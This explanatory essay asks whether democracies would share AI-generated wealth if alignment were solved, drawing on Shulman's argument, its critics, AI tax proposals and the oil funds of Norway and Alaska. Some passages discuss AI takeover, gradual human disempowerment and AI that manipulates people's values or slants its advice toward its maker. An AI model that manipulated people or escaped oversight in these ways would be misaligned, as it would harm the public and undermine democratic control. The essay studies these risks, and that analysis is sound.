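# Would Democracies Make AI Benefit People if Alignment and Interpretability Were Solved?

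## What the question assumes and how the dispute began

Researchers in AI alignment try to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want. Researchers in interpretability, a related field, study the inner workings of these systems to learn what they aim at and why they give the answers they do. Neither field has finished its work, but some writers on the future of AI assume that both have succeeded in order to isolate the political question of whether people at large would be better off if AI systems obeyed. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, has argued that in a democracy they would be, since voters would insist on a share of an enormously larger output. His critics doubt that voters would still have the power to make such demands.

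### The two assumptions

In this dispute, solved alignment means that AI systems reliably pursue what their operators intend. An operator is the person, company or government whose instructions a system follows. Solved interpretability means that people with access to a system can find out what its goals are and whether it is honest. These definitions leave open who the operator is, whether the operator's aims are good, and who has access to the system.

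Suppose three operators run copies of one model. A health ministry tells it to shorten the wait for cancer treatment without spending more, an advertiser tells it to keep people watching and buying, and a general tells it to plan the seizure of the parliament building and the main broadcasters, and to fly the drones. If alignment is solved, all three get what they asked for. The ministry gets shorter waits rather than a falsified waiting list, the advertiser gets real sales, and the general gets drones that carry out orders without delay. Solving alignment does not settle whether the viewers would, on reflection, want to have spent their evenings watching, or whether the general had a lawful order.

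Solved interpretability adds less than one might hope, because only people with access to a model can inspect it. The ministry's auditors can check that the model is not quietly favouring one supplier. The advertiser's engineers can check whether the model has learned to seek out lonely viewers, but they may welcome that result. The general's staff can check that the system will fire on command. The viewers and the members of parliament can check nothing unless a law gives them access. In the general's case, solving alignment and interpretability makes matters worse, because it removes a good reason for a plotter to fear the weapon, which is that he can neither predict nor inspect it.

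"Solved" also comes in degrees. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* breaks an AI safety goal into six components. One is scaling, or how confident one wants to be that the techniques will keep working as systems become more capable. The essay's target lies between safe access to one minimal capability and confidence about the most intelligent systems that physics allows. The dispute over Shulman's view requires at least that middle degree, because the machines have to stay obedient when they are capable enough to run an economy.

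### Obedience and benefit

Human benefit here means that people at large are better off, by their own considered judgement, in income, safety, freedom and say over their own future. An operator may or may not be aiming at that. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from a second, more demanding sense of "alignment". In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad describe the alignment problem as making sure that AI systems are properly aligned with "an appropriate set of values". Solving that problem includes giving the systems good aims, while solving the narrower problem of making them do what their operators intend does not.

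Suppose someone argues that researchers have solved alignment, so AI systems do what their operators intend, and that because aligned systems serve humanity, these systems do too. The argument fails because it shifts from the narrow sense of "aligned" to the demanding one. It needs a further premise that the operators want what is good for people at large, or that something compels them to act as if they did. Including good values in the initial assumption would also fix the argument, but it would assume away most of what the two sides disagree about. In Shulman's position, democratic governance is supposed to compel the operators, so the position depends heavily on the words "in democracies". Democratic governance here means rule by governments that voters can remove in fair elections and that are bound by courts and law.

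Wei Dai, in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, raised this point against a safety plan that defined alignment as developers' ability to steer their systems confidently. He asked why anyone should expect the developers, or the parts of government able to coerce them, to steer in a good direction. They would have to be benevolent at the start and remain so under the influence of power, persuasion and unfamiliar circumstances. One person who replied distinguished getting AI to follow instructions from getting it to do good things, and cared about a plan for the first only as part of a plan for the second. The podcast Clearer Thinking raises the same worry that, even with alignment solved, someone has to decide whom to trust with the result.

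Good intentions might not be enough either. Conitzer imagines humans whom some process has aligned to ants. The humans faithfully do tasks that ants can conceive of, such as building bridges and defending the nest. Because no ant has the concept of science, the humans never investigate the world, so the ants get everything they ask for but miss whatever science might have brought them. The analogy is imperfect because people, unlike ants, can ask a machine to look for things they have not thought of. Conitzer nonetheless thinks the difficulty may be fundamental, because people's concepts may be too limited to usefully guide a much more intelligent system.

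### The exchange of June and July 2024

The dispute took its present shape around a long podcast interview with Carl Shulman, published in two parts by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit organisation that gives career advice. The first part, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), came out on June 27, 2024, and runs for more than four hours. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which in the interview means AI able to accomplish whatever the most productive humans can. Shulman supposed that such a system would run on about 20 watts, as much as a human brain, and reasoned that this would lead to companies with no human managers, robots that build robots, and an economy whose growth no longer depends on the number of people. The first part also covered the distribution of income and the moral status of the machines. The second part,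 *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), followed on July 5.

For part of his argument, Shulman supposes that alignment has been solved, but he does not take this for granted. He had earlier discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast how AI systems might disempower humanity if alignment failed. In the second part of his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he named AI takeover as a threat in the period when AI begins to automate its own improvement, and said that a few extra months for safety work during that period could make an enormous difference.

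Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reviewed the first part of the interview before the second came out. The interview deals with six objections to Shulman's economic picture, including that growth has not yet sped up, that such fast doubling has no precedent, that extra intelligence brings declining returns, and that it all sounds crazy. Mowshowitz found all six unconvincing, but he complained that the interview left out a seventh. He asked why the AI systems would not soon control the future themselves, and why anyone would spend all that energy on human benefit, "even if you do 'solve alignment'".

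Mowshowitz thought Shulman assumed that things would turn out well unless something actively went wrong. Mowshowitz thought continued human control would be the strange outcome, and the one that needed explaining, in a world that changes beyond recognition every few months and where machines do all the work and do it better. Shulman also expected strong public pressure to tax the new wealth and redistribute it as money or services. Mowshowitz asked why that pressure would have any effect, and why democracies should last long in such conditions. By his account, the key assumption came up almost in passing, during an hour on the moral status of AI, after the speakers had already described a world in which humans stay in charge.

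The review mixes two complaints that need different answers. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could solve alignment while racing ahead, and he doubted that people would benefit if someone did. Only the second doubt bears on what democracies would do with obedient AI, and he supported it mostly with rhetorical questions. A reader commenting on the review wished that Shulman would say more about the part that begins by supposing alignment and interpretability solved, and that Mowshowitz would say more about how humans could fail to benefit even then. The reader still balked a little at talk of what happens "in democracies", though less than they had a couple of years earlier.

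Another commenter took up the request, arguing that human minds are not secure and that obedient machines might leave people with corrupted values, because it is easier to train a system to exploit human weaknesses than to defend them. The commenter also raised what researchers call the "alignment tax", which is whatever an aligned system loses in money, speed or performance compared with an unaligned one. If the tax is high, competitors may not adopt an alignment technique even if it works in the laboratory. Strictly, this lies outside the assumption, which concerns how the systems in use behave. But the same kind of competition can also push an operator to *intend* something reckless, which an obedient machine would then carry out.

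### What could happen and what would

Mowshowitz objected that the interview with Shulman describes a world with AGI but without superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, although superintelligence would surely follow. One commenter replied that Shulman was doing exploratory engineering, which the commenter called "Forecasting of optionality, not of actuality." On this reading, Shulman assumed certain capabilities and worked out what one could do with at least those, without implying that anyone will do it or that capabilities will stop there.

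Shulman's picture survives the objection about superintelligence if it is read as a claim about what is possible. If human-level machines could produce enough to make everyone rich, more capable machines could too, just as stronger steel could span any river that ordinary steel can. The picture also answers anyone who thinks there will be too little for everyone. If many people stayed poor in such a world, the cause would be decisions about distribution, not scarcity.

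The defence does not extend to the political claim that voters in a democracy would demand a share and get it, however. That is a prediction about how people and governments will behave, and Mowshowitz was entitled to ask for evidence. Greater capability does not make it physically harder to feed and house everyone, but it may well leave fewer people deciding whether to do so. A small group with very capable machines could take that decision away from the electorate.

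Shulman himself makes much the same distinction in the second part of the interview. He thinks no one should doubt that excellent forecasting and science in every area will be technologically feasible for an advanced society. But he says a society might not use them, because some actors may suppress knowledge that makes them uncomfortable and people may lack a way to verify the machines' advice in time for the early decisions that matter most. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, opened that conversation with a similar thought, that a society could in principle grow very rich while its public reasoning stayed poor.

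### Six conditions

For obedient machines to benefit people, several other conditions must hold, and solving alignment and interpretability does not guarantee them. One is lawful control, which means that whoever operates the most powerful systems must answer to courts and elected governments, as the general in the example did not. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai counts concentration of power among the "non-takeover AI risks", which remain even if AI never takes over. He suspects that the economics of a world with AGI may favour concentration and that the problem may have no good solution.

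Citizens must also keep political power once nobody needs their labour. Governments have long depended on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which has given people leverage. Some people warn of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. They expect this leverage to disappear even without a coup. Some of them also say that alignment, in any sense worth having, cannot be solved.

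The state also has to be able to act on what voters want, and a majority may want a policy that no agency has the authority to carry out. The newsletter issue in which Mowshowitz reviewed Shulman gave much more space to a June 2024 US Supreme Court decision that ended Chevron deference. Under that doctrine, judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision as law, but he thought it made AI harder to govern through existing statutes while officials learned more, and he did not expect Congress to pass good new ones.

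Elections steer a government only if voters can judge what it does. Shulman gives the example of a person who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and receives a recommendation that favours the company. Even if the advice is honest, the person needs a reason to believe that it is. Interpretability can give voters that reason only if someone they trust inspects the model.

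People's wants also have to remain their own. If considered judgement is the measure of benefit, an AI that reshapes that judgement makes the measure unreliable, and the public's contentment is weak evidence of benefit. Dai thinks defending against AI-powered manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which means understanding what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Ordinary consumer protection might achieve a good deal without meeting that very demanding standard.

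The remaining condition is that the people and minds affected by the decisions are included in making them. Foreigners cannot vote in the countries that own the machines, and digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have interests or moral standing of their own, cannot vote anywhere. Mowshowitz remarked that digital minds would make up nearly all the intelligences in the world Shulman describes. Dai lists their welfare as another risk that may remain after the problem of AI takeover is solved, because protecting it may require an understanding of consciousness that nobody yet has.

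If each of the six conditions had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, all six would hold only about 53 percent of the time. But the conditions are not independent, because voters who judge well are more likely to elect a government that can act, and a military coup would end several of the conditions at once. A failure also may not harm everyone equally, since a country can exclude foreigners entirely from AI's benefits while its own citizens grow rich.

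## Carl Shulman's argument: voters would share out a much larger output

Shulman made his case for democracies in the first part of the interview, after Wiblin asked about people who own nothing. If machines do every job better and more cheaply, someone without savings cannot earn a living and might join a permanent underclass. In Wiblin and Harris's transcript, Shulman replies that he is not worried about this and offers "a very simple argument".

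### The argument step by step

Shulman first argues that physical limits leave room for output to grow a great deal. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people now use. If machines captured 5 or 10 percent of it, each person's share would be about a million watts. That could power 50,000 human-level AI systems if each used 20 watts, as the brain does. A hundredfold rise in output looks modest next to what is physically possible, though growth may stop well short of that limit.

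Governments already redistribute a noticeable part of what their countries produce, and some spend about half of it. Shulman supposes that total wealth grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold while governments keep taking the same share. People would then be hundreds of times richer on average, without anyone having to become more generous.

Shulman also expects democracies to share more than they do now. High taxes on wages and investment currently shrink the economy, which gives even voters who favour redistribution a reason to limit it. But Shulman imagines an industrial base that has grown until only natural resources limit it. A government could then auction the rights to those resources at the market rate with "minimal disincentive effect", because charging for a resource such as sunlight doesn't reduce its supply.

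In the last step of his argument, Shulman considers how people would vote. If a typical person could earn $500,000 a year in wages, but would receive $100 million a year from sharing out the revenue from land and natural resources, he thinks the political pressure to share would be so strong that in democracies "this would not be a close call". Voters would also keep their wages, since an equal payout from resources would not reduce them.

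If growth arrives and governments keep spending as they do now, nobody would have to be poor. The conclusion that democracies would share *more* also depends on assuming that resources have become the limit on growth and that voters can still get the policies they want.

### What a small share would pay

If a country that produces $50,000 per person each year increased its output a hundredfold, it would produce $5 million per person. If the government paid out 30 percent of that equally, everyone would receive $1.5 million a year. If it paid out only 1 percent, everyone would receive $50,000, as much as the country produces per person today.

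| Growth in output | 1% shared equally | 5% shared equally | 30% shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $1,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| 10 times | $5,000 | $25,000 | $150,000 |
| 100 times | $50,000 | $250,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1,000 times | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $15 million |

If output grows a hundredfold, a government can keep everyone comfortable by sharing out only a small fraction of it. But if output only doubles, sharing out 1 percent gives each person $1,000, which is too little for people who have lost their jobs to live on. Shulman's conclusion is therefore much more likely to hold in a mature machine economy than while machines are still taking over the work.

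Those years could be hard even in a growing economy. Suppose output doubles to $100,000 a person while the share going to wages falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. Wages then drop from $30,000 to $20,000 a person. If the government taxes wages at 40 percent, its revenue from them falls from $12,000 to $8,000 a person, just as more people need help.

So "existing levels of redistribution" would not continue by themselves. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows formally that as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the most a government can raise by taxing labour approaches zero as a share of output. To keep the state's share of output at its present level, legislators would have to pass new taxes against the wishes of whoever owns the machines.

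The $100 million in Shulman's example is also a long way off. It is 2,000 times the $50,000 in the worked example, so a government could not pay it out of hundredfold growth even if it shared everything. If the payments came from resource revenue equal to 5 percent of output, the economy would first have to grow 40,000-fold. The figure illustrates which way voters would lean, but it is a poor guide to what they could collect in the first decades.

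### Taxing sunlight and taxing machines

Shulman's auctions would collect resource rent, which is the income from a scarce resource, such as land, oil or sunlight rights, minus the cost of using it. Suppose solar-powered machines on a patch of desert can earn $1,000 a year, and the panels and machines cost $700 a year, including the return investors need. The remaining $300 is rent. If several companies want the site, they will bid up to $300 a year for it, which goes to the government. The winner still builds because it still earns the return it needs. If the government charged more than $300, nobody would build, so the rent is the most it can take.

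A tax on the machines themselves, by contrast, discourages building them. If investors require a 5 percent return after tax and the government takes half of every return, a machine has to earn 10 percent to be worth building. A machine that would earn 7 percent doesn't get built, so the country loses both its output and the tax on it.

Korinek and Lockwood make the same distinction between the "normal return", which is the return needed to induce an investment given its risk, and rents, which are anything above that. Besides land, they list spectrum rights, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate. They also count monopoly profits, which matters for Shulman's timetable because a few dominant AI companies might earn large rents long before the world runs short of sunlight.

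Rents are hard to tell apart from normal returns. A huge profit may be the reward for a risky investment of a kind that usually fails, and investors who expect a tax on the successes will make fewer such investments. Known deposits of rare earths are fixed, but more exploration might find others. A government that cannot separate rents from normal returns has to tax both at the same rate and accept some lost investment.

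Korinek and Lockwood also observe that governments tax the rents of fixed factors, such as land, much less than economic theory recommends, partly because of politics. This should make Shulman less confident. Democracies can already tax land with little disincentive effect, but voters have not insisted on it. He could fairly answer that the sums are small today and would be enormous later. But landowners would then have proportionately more to lose, and much of the land a government might want to auction already belongs to someone.

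Timing also complicates a tax on capital. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, starts from a well-known theorem that the best tax on capital is zero before anyone has made any saving choices. Once people have made all of those choices, a tax can no longer discourage them, so the case for a zero rate no longer holds. Real governments always set taxes when some saving choices have been made and others haven't. During an AI boom, a government would be tempted to tax existing data centres, but the country would also want investors to build more.

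Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption when labour matters less to the economy but people still do the consuming. At a constant rate, the tax applies equally to present and future spending, so it does not discourage saving. It has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A consumption tax that adds 100 percent to prices matches a 50 percent tax on both. By the same reasoning, they advise against taxing the robots and computing hardware that businesses use, at least at this stage, and prefer to tax robot services and AI output when consumers buy them.

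A consumption tax fails if hardly any of the output goes to human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood describe an economy in which AI systems hold all the capital. One way to get there, which fits the assumption of obedient machines, is for a few owners to have everything they want and reinvest nearly all the rest. The government must then tax capital directly, much as one harvests a growing forest. If it takes a fraction τ of the stock each year, a higher τ means more to consume now and a smaller stock in every later year. Suppose people value well-being next year at β times well-being today. In the simplest version of the model the best rate is

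τ = 1 − β.

With β at 0.96, the government takes 4 percent a year. Under another set of standard assumptions, with rapid growth, the rate is about 11 percent. Either rate would pay for a great deal once the stock was large, but the calculation assumes that the government can collect from the owners of nearly everything.

### When the machines can move

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, are much less hopeful about natural resources. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they argue that once robots can replace all labour, the share of income going to owners of capital will rise towards 100 percent. The rich save more and find better investments, so the gap between them and everyone else would keep widening. They conclude that a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain this gap. They accept that the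 tax would slow growth more than a similar tax does now, because saving would then drive growth directly.

The tax has to be worldwide because capital can leave. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of machinery in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's machinery as the high-tax one after around a decade. At 100 percent, this takes one year. Robot factories would need no skilled workforce nearby, so they could go almost anywhere. A country that taxed less than its neighbours might soon outgrow them all, and then threaten anyone who tried to punish it.

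Land cannot be moved abroad, so a tax on natural resources avoids this problem as well as the drag on growth. Trammell and Patel accept both advantages but object that natural resources now earn only about 5 percent of the world's income. A tax that took more than all of that income would make the resources worthless to hold. They expect the share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, as Shulman describes, but they think it may stay low for a long time before then.

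How damaging this is depends on what the tax is for. In the worked example, 5 percent of output after hundredfold growth still pays everyone $250,000 a year, so Shulman's claim about poverty still holds. If output only doubles, it pays $5,000. Until resources become scarce, the tax would do little to narrow the gap between ordinary people and the owners of the machines, which is what Trammell and Patel care about.

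Competition between countries can also indirectly limit the resource rents that governments collect. Investors who find one desert too expensive can build in another, so while good sites are plentiful, a government can charge only for its site's advantage over the next best one. Its bargaining power grows as the empty sites fill up. No state owns the oceans or outer space, so none can auction them, and Shulman says that most of the Earth's natural resources lie outside any country's territory. He worries that a leading power could claim these resources, which raises the separate question of sharing between countries.

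In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Brian Albrecht, another economist, doubts that labour's share of income will fall to zero. He explains that this would require either that machines replace people perfectly in every task, or that the return on new capital stay above what investors require forever, however much capital there is. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent for waiting, each new machine has to earn 33 percent a year.

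Albrecht argues that while people still earn wages, a tax on capital would end up hurting them. Investors would build less until their after-tax return recovered, so workers would have fewer machines to work with and their wages would fall. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, because people could still save less. The argument concerns wages before any payout, and a government could use the revenue to compensate workers. Still, the argument is a strong objection to financing the early years by taxing new machines. It does not apply to Shulman's auctions, and Albrecht relays another economist's point that governments could still tax consumption or a fixed factor such as land.

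### Owning part of the companies

A government can also share in the gains through a public wealth fund, which holds shares on behalf of citizens and pays them a dividend or spends the income on public services. Korinek and Lockwood like such funds partly as insurance, because nobody knows how much AI will change the economy. If progress stalls, the shares return little, but people still have their wages. If machines take over the work, the shares should pay more at about the time that tax revenue from wages falls.

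The idea moved from economics papers into American politics in 2026. In April, OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper proposing a fund that would include people "not invested in financial markets", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. According to a summary on the website corsummit, the fund would be managed nationally, get part of its initial money from AI companies, and invest in both AI firms and other businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reported that the plan also included dividends for citizens. The commitment is loose, since OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and leaves the choice among them to the democratic process.

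Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, went much further in June. According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, his bill would impose a one-time tax on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. They would pay it by transferring half of their equity to a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. The fund would distribute 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The plan also provides money for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

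A thousand dollars a year is not enough to live on, but the payment would rise with the value of the companies' shares. If the shares became a hundred times as valuable and the fund kept paying 5 percent, each person would receive about $100,000 a year. The bill would therefore give voters a claim that grows with the machine economy now, while they certainly have political power, so they would not have to win a new tax later.

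Investors lose nothing if the state buys the shares at the market price. Taking half the shares is a tax on capital that already exists, which does little harm provided everyone believes it will happen only once. Korinek and Lockwood consider such levies impractical because investors will suspect that a government that has done it once will do it again. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake to 10 percent of any listed company.

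Ownership would also give the government some control over company decisions. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* describes a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, which could use the fund's votes to block decisions that are bad for the country. But the magazine points out that taxpayers would depend on the companies' success, even when it involves building data centres they dislike and displacing jobs. A government that relied on AI dividends would have a reason to be lenient with the companies.

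These proposals are some evidence of the pressure Shulman predicts, and they have appeared before mass unemployment. TAG24 reported that Donald Trump had considered government purchases of AI shares, and that his officials disagreed over whether to put the shares into accounts for children or a sovereign wealth fund. It also gave the Sanders bill virtually no chance of passing Congress. So far there is interest across parties in sharing the gains, but nothing close to the easy victory Shulman expects once the sums become large.

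The speed of change may be a bigger obstacle than opposition. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) lists the great fiscal innovations of the past, from the welfare state in the late nineteenth century to value added taxes in the late twentieth. Governments adopted each one in response to a major change in the economy, sometimes belatedly. Shulman thinks the shift to an economy and an army run by machines could happen within one election cycle.

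### Whether voters keep their power

Wiblin raised the most serious objection, asking why people would keep the power to vote for redistribution once the state needed neither their taxes nor their military service. He also suggested that whoever held power might still keep everyone in luxury, because doing so would take only perhaps 1 percent of output.

Wiblin had asked why people would still have votes that counted. Shulman began his answer with "in democracies", then described the auctions, the $100 million and the voters who would want it. This explains why people with votes would use them to demand a share, but not why those votes would still count. Shulman agreed that things could go very badly in dictatorships. Some oil-rich governments share their revenue widely while others let a small elite steal it, and a ruler who no longer needs soldiers or taxpayers loses a practical reason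 not to abuse them.

Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the interview in 2024 but accepts part of Shulman's argument. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, he writes that if people kept meaningful democratic control while inequality became extreme, he would expect massive redistribution, and that a very small tax would be enough to make everyone rich. However, he does not believe that an electorate with no economic or military power would remain in control, and he regards any payout to such an electorate as charity.

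A ruler's charity might still provide the money. If output grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would give everyone $50,000 a year. But the ruler could stop giving it whenever he liked, and people would have no say over anything else he did, so this arrangement would fall well short of what human benefit requires.

Trammell and Patel also write that redistribution should become easier "as long as democracy lasts", and they suggest why voters might keep their power. Power, they argue, may come from being able to destroy as well as from being needed for production. If many people could cause great damage, for instance with engineered viruses, the powerful would have to take them into account. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment, replied in a comment on the essay that such weapons endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and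 that if the threat did work, a government would have a reason to want fewer free people around. His reply does not prove that people would lose this leverage, but it is a good reason not to design a constitution that depends on it.

Shulman gives a better answer later in the interview, when he discusses automated police. Their designers could make them obey only the president, or make them also answer to a parliament or a larger electorate, and whichever arrangement came first might be very hard to change. He therefore wants democracies to settle this early, with legislatures passing rules in advance on what anyone may program into these systems. Training the most advanced ones would require a supermajority that includes opposition parties, and supreme courts would have immediate jurisdiction over disputes. Free emigration would at least give the victims of the worst regimes somewhere to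 go.

Solved interpretability would make this plan far more practical, since inspectors with access could confirm whom the machines obey, but it would not get the rules passed. Shulman expects agreement because those who now have influence should want a deal before the transition, while any of them might still lose. That is a good reason as long as the outcome is uncertain, but a government, party or company that can see it is about to win has much less reason to sign.

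## Norway, Alaska and the oil autocracies: income that needs few workers

Oil is the nearest historical parallel to an economy in which machines do the work. A few thousand people on offshore platforms can bring in enough money to run a small country, and the money goes to whoever controls the oil. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Carl Shulman contrasted oil states that share their revenue, such as Norway and Alaska, with those where a small elite steals it. He expects democracies with advanced AI to resemble Norway and Alaska.

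Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) takes its definition of the term from earlier work on the Middle East. In a rentier state, foreigners pay the rents, the government receives them directly, and few people help produce them. Countries that export crops don't qualify, because farming employs many people, seldom yields rents, and its income usually goes to private sellers. AI could need even fewer workers than oil does. It is less certain that the government would receive the money, since AI revenue now goes to companies.

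### Norway

Norway taxes the profits of oil companies at 78 percent. They can deduct their investments, so the tax falls mostly on resource rent. The companies have kept drilling. The state also owns stakes in the oil fields and about two thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. This is good evidence for Shulman's claim that a government can take most of the rent from a natural resource without stopping its use.

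The Norwegian state puts its net income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests it abroad. The fund received its first money in 1996 and held 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026). The newsletter Universal Asset Owners (2026) puts this at roughly $2.29 trillion, which is about $400,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

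Norway's government moves money from the fund into its yearly budget, where it pays for the same things as taxes do, instead of sending cheques to citizens. Since 2001 a spending rule has limited these transfers, on average over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. At 3 percent, the fund can now supply about $12,000 a person each year without shrinking.

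Oil is now a minor source of the fund's growth. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026) reports that the investments earned 1,753 billion kroner in the first half of 2026, while new money added 89 billion. Shares make up 72 percent of the fund and include large technology companies, so Norwegians already own a small part of the AI industry. They turned temporary oil income into a lasting stake in other people's businesses, and the proposals for public AI funds have the same aim.

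Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) names the Norwegian people as the fund's owner, represented by the government and parliament. Norway's spending rule is only a guideline, and parliament could change the law on the fund by an ordinary majority, so voters could elect a party that promised to spend all of it. They have not done so, although the fund is now many times larger than a year's public spending.

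Much of the explanation probably lies in the institutions Norway had before it found oil. It has had a constitution since 1814, its governments have answered to parliament since 1884, and all women gained the vote in 1913. When oil companies made the first big find in late 1969, Norway already had courts, parties, a free press and a civil service that could collect oil revenue honestly, and no group that wanted to steal the revenue controlled the state.

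According to Ross, Norway's fuel exports were worth 13.5 percent of its output in 1995, compared with 18.8 percent in Venezuela, and Iran's were worth 12 percent in 1983. A country's reliance on oil is therefore a poor guide to how its government will use the revenue. Norway's history suggests that the institutions a country has when money from AI arrives will matter a great deal. Its example is less useful to a country whose institutions are already weak, or whose companies become powerful before the state has worked out how to tax them.

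### Alaska

Alaska pays people directly. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties, and some related revenue, into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest this capital but cannot spend it without another amendment. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) describes the fund's two aims as saving for the future and keeping politicians from wasting the large oil revenues the state was about to receive.

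Alaska's constitution did not require a dividend. The legislature created one in 1980 and tried to favour the majority by paying long-standing residents more than newcomers, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the right to equal protection. The state sent out its first dividends, of $1,000 each, in 1982.

Under the formula in state law, officials add up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and take 21 percent of the total. Half of that goes to dividends, split equally among everyone eligible. For example, if the fund earned $15 billion over five years, 21 percent would be $3.15 billion, and half of that, $1.575 billion, would go to dividends. If 630,000 people were eligible, each would receive $2,500.

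The legislature followed the formula in its 2016 budget and set aside an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of it, leaving $695.65 million, or $1,022 a person. The legislature never voted on overturning the veto, which would have taken three quarters of its members. Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the cut his hardest decision as governor, but thought it necessary for dividends to continue.

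State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently set aside the fund's income for dividends, so officials had to pay the full amount and the governor could not reduce it. The case depended on a clause in Alaska's constitution that forbids dedicating state revenue to a special purpose. The framers had considered such dedication "a fiscal evil" because it takes control of spending away from the elected branches.

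In August 2017 the court ruled against Wielechowski. It held that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for income coming out. Dividends therefore need a new appropriation every year, which the governor can reduce. In the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, the losing side complained that the governor and the legislature could now ignore a law that required payment. Alaskans had received dividends under a formula for over three decades, and many had come to regard the full amount as theirs, although legally it had always depended on politicians choosing to pay.

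Since then the amount has depended on the budget. In June 2017 the legislature set that year's dividend at $1,100 (Hughes 2017, *PFD amount announced*). The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, and fell to $1,312 the next year, according to the Juneau Empire. In 2024 it was $1,702, including about $298 of one-time help with energy costs, the paper reported in *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*.

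Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a 2025 dividend of about $3,900, but lawmakers approved $1,000. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) called this the smallest in the state's history after inflation. The 2026 payment is $1,200, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026), but $200 of that is energy relief, so the dividend itself is still $1,000.

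The fund is still large. It is worth $86.3 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). But the state now depends on it for revenue. Each year the state may draw 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, and this draw supplies more than 60 percent of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, as the corporation announced in January 2026. Five percent of the current value is about $4.3 billion. Paying $1,000 to 600,000 people takes $0.6 billion of that, while paying $3,900 would take more than $2.3 billion and leave much less for schools and roads.

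Alaska has had no state income tax since 1980, and cutting the dividend lets the state raise money without taxing wages. The cut takes the same amount from a cleaner as from a surgeon. In 2025 each person received $1,000 instead of $3,900, which left a family of four with $11,600 less. Fortune (2025) reported that some Alaskans spend the dividend on tires or a holiday, while others rely on it in a state where groceries and heating can be very expensive.

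Most of the oil money that Alaskans no longer receive in cash pays for public services, so they still share the wealth, which is all Shulman's prediction requires. But he also expects voters to press hard for large payouts, and Alaskans have not restored the old dividend formula, even though it would pay each of them thousands of dollars more. The most likely reason is that they also want services and low taxes, and the fund cannot pay for all of these and large dividends. A hundredfold rise in output would remove most of that conflict. Until then, designers of an AI dividend can learn from Alaska, where the constitution protects the fund's capital but leaves the use of its earnings to legislators, who fight over it every year.

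### Oil without voters

Equatorial Guinea had no such institutions when companies found large amounts of oil there in the 1990s. Teodoro Obiang had ruled since a coup in 1979. Foreign companies ran the wells, and Obiang did not need to tax his people. Oil made the country one of the richest in Africa by output per person, while much of the population stayed poor. In 2017 a French court convicted Obiang's son, the vice-president, of laundering embezzled public money.

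Qatar's citizens get a share of the country's income even though they have almost no power over the government. They pay no income tax and receive free health care and schooling, cheap loans for houses, and well-paid government jobs. Qatar held its first election for most seats on its advisory council in 2021, then returned to appointing all the members after a referendum in 2024.

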